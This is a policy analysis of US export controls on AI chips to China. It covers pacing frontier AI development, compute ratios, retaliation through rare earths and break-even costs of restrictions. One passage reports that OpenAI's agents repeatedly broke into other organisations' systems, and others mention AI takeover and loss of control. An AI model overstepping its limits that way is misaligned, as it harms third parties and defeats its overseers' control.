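A rule based on safeguards could cause a much longer delay. If the safety research turned out to be hard, the rule might hold a model back for longer than the American lead, and Amodei's two conditions would conflict. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports the three export-control bills in the annual defence bill.

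In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a paper from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting the work of improving models to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up a more durable system. A year is longer than nearly every estimate of the current American lead over China, so the slowdown would satisfy Amodei's limit only if China slowed down too, whether by agreement or because it lacked chips or models to copy.

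### Forethought's argument that the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack starts from the size of the compute gap instead of the lag. He considers pacing, by which he means limiting research and development while companies keep selling and using their existing models. He assumes pacing is good for safety and asks only whether it would endanger American security.

He first argues that pacing may slow development only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. This is plausible for accidents that better testing would have caught, but it can't justify a long slowdown, because avoiding setbacks of a few months a year would save only those few months.

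The main argument is about research speed. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart because more companies share the American total. Research speed increases less than proportionally with compute, so he estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5, as in Gan's model.

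Under these assumptions, pacing doesn't have to reduce the lead. The American laboratory could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Alternatively, it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory. It would then progress about 1.4 times as fast and extend its lead, with 43% of its compute left for other things.

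Parrack adds that compute determines how many AI workers a country can run. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in the armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total is one unit).

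He considers three objections to this. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American law or rivalry keeps American companies apart. The seriousness of this objection depends on how concentrated Chinese compute already is. If the leading Chinese laboratory has less than 29% of the country's compute, pooling all of it would give China more than the leading American laboratory has. With a 20% share, for example, China would have 1.4 times the American laboratory's compute and about 1.2 times its research speed. China would have to cut off its own customers to use all its chips this way. The United States could respond with a joint project, but it would need time to organise one.

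Another objection is that export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down, which would greatly weaken the argument. If the national compute ratio fell from nine to three, as in Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario for China in 2030, and the ratio between laboratories fell in proportion, the American laboratory would have only 1.2 times its counterpart's compute and do research about 8% faster. It would have almost nothing to spare for safety. Anyone who accepts Parrack's case for pacing therefore has a reason to support compute restrictions at least until the slowdown ends.

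The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The 1.9-fold advantage holds only at equal capability, and a Chinese developer with a better model would also have better AI researchers. American officials would have to judge the lead from released models and tests, which give estimates from one to ten months. If they believed they were six months ahead but were only three months ahead, a slowdown they thought was safe would put China in front. Extra compute should help the United States recover, unless China's better model already made up for having fewer chips.

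### What developers have done with earlier leads

The best example of a developer using a lead for safety is Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. Fifteen weeks passed between the model's first internal use and the general release of Fable 5, and defenders used part of that time to repair software. In an earlier case, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when the company was well ahead of its competitors, and spent more than six months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it in March 2023.

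In both cases, the developer delayed the product more than the research. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos in their own work throughout those 15 weeks, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, based on an older model, while it was still testing GPT-4. ChatGPT's success then led competitors to rush out their own products.

OpenAI has also interrupted training, pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026, according to Parekh. But Parrack describes such pauses as forced, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems. They show that a company will stop after serious incidents, but not that it would choose to use a lead for prevention.

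Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Better evidence would come from the audited reports that Larsen and Dean propose, in which companies disclose how they divide their compute. In their illustration, a company uses 64% for improving its models and 4% for research that doesn't improve them, such as safety work. Comparing real figures from years when the lead was long and years when it was short would show whether companies use a longer lead for safety.

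Competition among American companies is a reason to doubt that the extra time would go to safety. These companies have been ahead of China by an average of about seven months since 2023, but none has been free to use that lead, because each has had American rivals close behind. Karpf describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' money. A compute restriction on China lengthens the national lead without changing that race. So the companies will use the extra time for safety only if they also coordinate or the government makes them slow down, as Amodei's second step requires.

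The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a rough precedent for using a lead to bargain. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. Both countries kept developing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949. The United States had time to make an offer, but its lead was not enough to get the Soviet Union to accept.

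### Whether a lead encourages more racing

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments are giving up safety rules to gain leads that don't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Each government that drops its rules gives the other a reason to do the same, and both end up less safe. He also disputes that deregulation speeds innovation, since clear rules can attract investment.

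Benchmark percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but the observed lag of several months supports Abiri's main point that speed alone gives only a temporary advantage. His argument is weaker against compute restrictions, which create a lead by slowing the rival, so the leader doesn't have to abandon any of its own safety rules. Anthropic argues instead that companies and governments skip precautions when the race is close. In Harris and Vickers's model, effort is also lower when the gap is wide.

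Which effect is stronger probably depends on how a government treats the lead. The lead can reduce the pressure if officials regard it as room for caution. But if they think it must never shrink, any safety measure that delays development by a month will look like a concession to China, however long the lead is. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind this second attitude, that whoever first develops human-level AI wins everything.

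Some critics also reject the premise that China would continue at full speed if the United States slowed down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and author, calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. If he is right, the United States could slow down by more than its lead and would need export controls less. But both he and Amodei are predicting what Beijing would do in a situation that has not occurred.

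### Whether restrictions spoil cooperation

Chinese critics say the United States can't ask for China's cooperation while trying to contain it. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay further proof that the United States is seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's help but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and access to models.

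These comments come from a ministry and a newspaper that would be expected to oppose the controls, but the logic is sound. China has little reason to join a slowdown whose stated purpose is to keep it behind, or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres while Washington is looking for chips to block. Goldstein and Salib start from the same observation but conclude that the United States should threaten more pressure.

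Anthropic believes that China is more likely to engage on safety when the American lead is large. The evidence so far is mixed. In September 2026, with the chip controls in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so restrictions have not ruled out modest, mutually beneficial cooperation. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, and Washington imposed the rental rule two months later. An agreement to limit development would be the real test, and China might well ask for chips in return.

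### Whether a rival would act before it falls too far behind

Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

A government that expects to become permanently weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Negotiation can't easily prevent this, because the stronger country can't guarantee how it will behave once it has the advantage. A compute restriction increases the danger of war if it makes Chinese leaders expect to be weaker for longer. It may also reduce what they would lose in a conflict over Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of America's advanced AI chips, and the less China can buy from it, the smaller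 China's share of the damage if production stops.

However, a war would do China enormous damage whatever happened to the chips, and a lag of a few months would not leave it permanently behind. The danger of war should be greatest in the scenario Anthropic prefers, where the US lead is one to two years and keeps growing as AI takes over research. China's leaders might believe the US had a decisive lead even if it didn't, so American officials who exaggerate the advantage could create that danger without getting the benefits of a real lead.

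Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by suggesting that AI might escape human control but would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is less convincing, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

### Whether adoption matters more than being first

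The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a different objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, have made countries powerful through wide adoption, not a monopoly on the invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. It could do this because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in much of consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States adopted computers more widely and stayed ahead economically.

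Adoption of this kind takes decades, so a lead of a few months at the frontier hardly matters. Suppose American models are 12 months ahead, but it takes four years for half of American companies to adopt each new capability. If it takes two and a half years for half of Chinese companies, China reaches that level of adoption six months earlier despite starting a year later.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It lists domestic adoption and global distribution among the areas of competition, and in its unfavourable scenario China gains the advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster. But it considers model quality more important. The disagreement is about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. An AI system that can install itself and do a whole job might need fewer trained people and less reorganisation than a machine tool. Finding software flaws already works this way, as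 the Firefox case shows, but most factories and hospitals still have to change how they work before a better model helps them much.

Ding's argument counts against restrictions that aim only to protect a lead at the frontier. It is weaker against restrictions that cause a general shortage of compute in China, because a shortage would also slow China's adoption of AI. The United States would still have to use its own larger supply of compute, and export controls don't train the engineers it needs to do that.

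## Cost estimates and when a temporary restriction repays them

Even if Washington uses a lead well, the restriction that produced it may cost more than the lead is worth. Some costs, such as lost sales, show up in company accounts. Chinese retaliation may never happen, but it would be very expensive if it did. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefit in money, so it makes sense to start from the costs and work out how much each month of delay would have to be worth to cover them.

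### Lost sales and the research they pay for

ITIF, a think tank that favours minimal controls, estimates that American chipmakers would lose $77 billion in the first year if they sold nothing to China, $38 billion if they lost half their Chinese sales and $19 billion if they lost a quarter. These figures cover every kind of chip, including sensors and memory for ordinary products, most of which the current rules do not restrict. A Fox News opinion column attacking the AI chip controls puts lost sales at $50 billion a year. At a 70% margin, that means $35 billion in lost profit and about $7.5 billion in lost tax. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), an article for investors, gives a higher figure.

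Chinese demand for $50 billion of American AI chips is plausible. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) mentions reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, which would cost more than $50 billion at $25,000 each. But Nvidia sold China only $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That is a pace of about $10 billion a year, and Beijing's own import limits probably explain part of the shortfall.

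A chipmaker also loses nothing on a blocked sale if someone else buys the chip at the same price. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up only 2% of it. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers have all struggled to keep up with demand. So the cost to chipmakers is

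lost profit = blocked sales × margin × (1 − share resold)

With $50 billion of blocked sales and a 70% margin, the loss is $35 billion if Nvidia resells none of the chips, $17.5 billion if it resells half and nothing if it resells them all.

This argument depends on the AI boom continuing. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If demand elsewhere fell, Nvidia could have more chips than it could sell, and losing the Chinese market would hurt much more.

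Lost research is a smaller worry, at least for Nvidia. ITIF calculates that losing the entire Chinese market would cut American chipmakers' $56 billion of R&D by $14 billion, but it assumes they always spend 17.7% of revenue on R&D. Nvidia spends about 7.5%. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $13.4 billion on R&D, 62% more than a year earlier, and $39 billion on buying back its own shares (NVIDIA, 2026). With that much spare cash, it can lose a market without cutting research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* makes a stronger case that lost sales would reduce research at companies that own factories, because they have to spread huge fixed costs over as many chips as they can sell.

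Sudden rule changes add further costs. When Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. Nvidia ultimately recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. Announcing a new rule in advance would avoid some of this loss, but would also give Chinese companies time to stockpile.

### Retaliation through rare earths

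China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in motor magnets and many other products, and can retaliate by withholding them. Industries that use rare earths produce about 4% of American GDP, or $1.2 trillion, by an estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Has $1.2 Trillion Rare Earths Leverage Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Semafor's *China rare-earth export curbs risk $6.5 trillion in production* (2026) gives a larger figure from the International Energy Agency. Both figures cover all output that depends on rare earths. The loss from a cut-off would be much smaller, because some manufacturers have stocks or can find substitutes.

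*Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an 80% cut in rare earths supply would lower American GDP by 1.5% over periods of less than a year. American allies would also lose output, with GDP falling 1.8% in Japan and 1.2% in Germany. Over longer periods the losses would become negligible as industries adapt. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so a six-month cut would cost the United States about $225 billion.

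Retaliation can end a restriction, and it has already done so once. In July 2025 the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Beijing has so far not carried out the threat over the rental rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November Beijing extended its suspension of the broadest rare earth controls, but only until January. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that by 24 November it had also extended a similar suspension for other critical minerals, to 27 January 2027. Both suspensions end before the rental rule's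 grace period does, on 17 February, so China could still let the controls take effect before then. Chip restrictions account for only part of this risk, since Semafor describes the broadest rare earth controls as a response to American tariffs.

### Enforcement, allies and ordinary users

Enforcement is probably the cheapest part of a restriction. The US government hopes to have 65 export-control officers abroad by the end of 2027. If each cost $1 million a year including support, the total would be $65 million a year. The American software company Cadence alone paid about $213 million in 2025 to settle charges over sales to a Chinese military university, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exporters probably spend more on compliance than the government spends on enforcement. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had created two senior compliance and intelligence posts and developed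 software to detect smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia will also make smaller cloud companies verify who is using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

Strain with allies is harder to estimate in dollars. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's policy changes leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan, and give other countries a reason to depend less on American AI. A rule aimed at China can also restrict friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, including Israel and India, according to ITIF. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rental rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Much of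 that loss probably falls on data-centre operators in South-east Asia, though the delayed business may still go ahead.

Ordinary people in China probably lose the most. Ma, Wang and Zhu's trade model, which represents the controls as export taxes, estimates that they lower China's real income by 0.39% to 0.82%. In an economy of about $20 trillion, that is a loss of $80 billion to $160 billion a year, compared with $15 billion to $18 billion for the United States. American cost estimates usually leave out China's losses, but they should be included if everyone's welfare counts equally. People elsewhere also lose if cheap Chinese open-weight models arrive later. American users may gain slightly, because chips that don't go to China ease the shortage in the United States.

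### A rough yearly total

The table adds up the American costs that are easiest to price, using illustrative assumptions. Lost profit is based on an assumed $50 billion of blocked sales. The expected cost of retaliation is the annual chance that China cuts rare earth supplies by 80% for 12 months, multiplied by the $450 billion this would cost.

| Yearly cost, in billions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
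|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit on chips | 0 (all resold) | 17.5 (half resold) | 35 (none resold) |
| Expected retaliation | 4.5 (1% chance) | 11 (2.5% chance) | 45 (10% chance) |
| Enforcement and compliance | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 30 | 82 |

Nearly all of the range comes from uncertainty about whether Nvidia can find other buyers and how likely China is to retaliate. The table leaves out strain on alliances, as well as the sales and leverage the United States would lose later if China learns to supply itself.

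### How much a month of delay must be worth

A restriction breaks even when each month of delay is worth

(yearly cost × years + later losses) / (months of delay × chance that the delay matters)

A delay matters if the rival would otherwise have gained an important capability during it and the leader uses the time well. At the middle estimate of $30 billion a year, a three-year restriction costs $90 billion. If it delays the rival by six months and the delay is certain to matter, each month must be worth at least $15 billion for the restriction to break even. The next table varies both assumptions.

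| Delay | Certain to matter | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $45 billion | $90 billion | $450 billion |
| 6 months | $15 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| 12 months | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | $75 billion |

Later losses can raise the cost considerably. If Chinese chipmakers keep some of the customers they gained and American companies lose another $10 billion a year for five years, the total rises to $140 billion, and each of the six months has to be worth $23 billion to cover it.

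Whether a month could be worth that much depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. If a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, a year of American output, lowering its probability by 0.05 percentage points would make a month of extra preparation worth $15 billion. A reduction of that size will seem plausible to someone who thinks the risk is several per cent and that safety research can reduce it, but not to someone who expects AI to develop like other software.

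The same method can test a single decision, such as whether to sell China 2 million H200s. The sale would add 43% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to Chinese companies. By the delay formula, refusing the sale would delay them by about 1.7 months at 12-fold annual growth. Each month of delay would cost $20 billion in lost profit if Nvidia could resell none of the chips, or $10 billion if it could resell half. At 50-fold growth, the delay would shrink to 1.1 months, and these costs would rise to $32 billion and $16 billion.

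### How the answer depends on when powerful AI arrives

A delay is worth most if the important capability arrives while the restriction is in force and before China can make enough chips of its own. If each of the two events is equally likely to happen in any month until it does, the chance that the capability comes first is

s / (a + s)

where a is the median wait for the capability and s is the median wait for self-supply. We also have to multiply by the chance that at least one of them happens before the restriction ends. The table assumes a three-year restriction, a six-month delay and a median wait of four years for self-supply, which is close to the most optimistic forecasts for China.

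| Median wait for the capability | Chance that it arrives in time | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 62% | $24 billion |
| 4 years | 32% | $46 billion |
| 10 years | 15% | about $100 billion |

For a short restriction, the forecast for AI matters much more than the forecast for Chinese self-supply. If the median wait for self-supply is eight years, the chances in the first and last rows rise only to 68% and 17%, because the restriction ends after three years anyway.

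*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (Brookings, 2026) argues for loosening controls if AI that far surpasses humans is not close. Strict controls would then shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs, without winning the United States a decisive advantage. Brookings cites an article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, that argues the opposite for a world in which superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate quickly, and China is racing at full speed. In that world, the article argues, the United States should tighten controls on every part of the supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

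The two sides agree on much of the logic but differ in their forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI measured an acceleration, which shows that Brookings was wrong to think in February 2026 that progress had reached a plateau. The acceleration weakens the case for loosening restrictions, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

Faster progress raises the chance that an important capability arrives while the restriction is in force, but it also shortens the delay that a given loss of compute causes. In the H200 example, going from 12-fold to 50-fold growth shortens the delay by more than a third, so the chance that the delay matters would have to rise by nearly 60% to compensate.

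The forecast also affects which inputs to restrict. Limits on chips and rented compute take effect quickly, which suits someone who expects a critical period within two years. ITIF, which expects a long contest, prefers controls on chipmaking equipment. These take effect more slowly and cost American and allied toolmakers sales, but they leave Nvidia free to sell chips.

### Ways to make a restriction temporary

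An expiry date forces the government to reconsider and limits the cost if the restriction isn't working. But the restriction may expire just before the capability arrives, and the lag it creates can mostly fade within a year after that. It would be safer to set a review date and say in advance what evidence would justify renewal, such as signs that AI was rapidly speeding up its own development.

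Another approach raises the limit as the best chips improve. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration planned to let China buy chips about 18 months behind the best. At the recent pace of improvement, a chip that old is about half as fast as the newest one. A Chinese developer that bought the same number of chips would be set back by about 3.5 months rather than 18, and one that bought twice as many would lose very little. The chips China could buy would also keep improving as fast as America's.

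Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead allow only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers wouldn't automatically benefit from American progress in chip design. The limit would loosen as Huawei improves and the restriction becomes less useful. But a Chinese buyer has little reason to choose an American chip that is no better than Huawei's and that Washington could cut off.

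Volume caps limit the total number of chips sold to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the current cap, half of American shipments, could allow up to 2 million H200s. They would aim to hold the American advantage in total compute at about 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar would stop sales whenever the advantage fell below 10 to 1. If the advantage is 10 to 1 today and China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, selling 2 million H200s would cut it to about 7 to 1. Keeping it at 8.5 to 1 would allow sales of only about 800,000.

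A target ratio depends on chip counts that may be badly wrong. If China really had 6 million H100-equivalents, the advantage would already be below 8 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that one mistake in a yearly estimate would let through or block a whole year of orders, and the chips would last several years. Also, as Huawei makes more chips, the American advantage shrinks and Moolenaar's rule stops American sales, which leaves the whole market to Huawei just when it can supply more of it.

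Rented access is easier to withdraw than a chip already in a Chinese data centre. Washington could license renting for a few months at a time, collect the revenue and stop issuing licences if AI development reached a dangerous point. The November 2026 rule makes this possible because the Commerce Department reviews large data centres case by case. The leverage would last only if Chinese developers kept renting after seeing Washington cut off access once.

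A restriction could also end in exchange for an agreement, such as one limiting AI development. China might find this more believable than a promised end date, because its own actions would end the restriction. But Washington can trade a restriction away only once. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected to negotiating security controls in exchange for trade concessions or revenue, which earlier administrations had refused to do. If Beijing learns that it can remove chip controls by withholding magnets, it has less reason to offer limits on AI.

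### Whether anyone believes a restriction will end

Commitment theory implies that a restriction discourages self-supply only if the rival believes it will ease later. Chinese buyers have little reason to believe this. In 2025 Washington reversed its halt on H20 sales within months and then asked for 15% of the proceeds, and it restricted renting less than a year after approving the H200. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said the door must be locked on advanced chips going to China and "the key must be thrown away" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, attacked the sales just as strongly, so the restrictions might not ease even if the other party took power in Washington.

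Relaxing a restriction may not undo Chinese companies' incentive to use domestic suppliers. Suppose a Chinese company saves $200 million a year by using only Nvidia chips, but would lose $1 billion if Washington cut it off. It should keep a Chinese supplier as insurance if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is more than 20% a year. A careful company would assume a higher risk, because Washington cut off H20 sales and large-scale renting within 20 months of each other. The company may also use each relaxation to stockpile American chips, which gives it more compute without making it more dependent on American suppliers.

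Events after the H200 approval fit this. China bought some of the chips but kept restricting imports, and its own chipmakers continued to gain customers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It also reports that Chinese buyers of older kinds of chip are switching to domestic suppliers because they fear new controls, the government pushes them to, and Chinese chips have improved. Even a believable American promise not to impose new controls would remove only the first reason.

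Nvidia doesn't count on the restrictions being relaxed either. In August and November 2026, it left Chinese sales of data-centre computing chips out of its forecast for the next quarter. A company that expects no sales has little reason to reserve factory capacity for them, so a brief relaxation may not bring China many chips even if Beijing wants them.

### Keeping China dependent

Huang told the Senate that the United States benefits most when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. On this view, sales to China bring in revenue, keep Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software and deny Huawei the customers it needs to improve. They also give Washington something to withhold in a crisis. Huang added that America should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Nvidia says it would support congressional limits on chip transfers,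 so it no longer argues for unlimited sales, at least in public.

Critics answer that China won't stay dependent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and that it restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones become able to replace them. If China does replace them, American sales give it more compute while it is short of chips, and Nvidia loses the market later anyway.

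Dependence also gives leverage only over future supply, because a chip that China has already bought keeps working. Nvidia's case is therefore stronger for renting chips than for selling them. The rental rule disrupted Chinese developers' plans within days, which shows that they depended on American chips abroad. But using this leverage weakens it, because every developer that loses access has a new reason to buy from Huawei.

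Rare earths suggest that a country can keep its leverage for years after using it if the input it controls is hard to replace. As Western governments tried to build other sources of supply, public funding for new critical mineral projects more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, according to Hiru News. Yet China's share of rare earth refining fell only from 90% to 85% in those two years, and may still be 70% in 2035. Advanced chipmaking equipment may be at least as hard for China to replace. AI chips are probably somewhat easier, since Huawei already makes millions of weaker ones.

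As long as a memory shortage limits Huawei's output, selling more American chips does little to preserve China's dependence. That should change around 2028, so a restriction that is strict now and loosens then would give up the least leverage. But some forecasters expect AI to take over much of its own development that same year, and anyone who trusts those forecasts would want the restriction to be tightest then.
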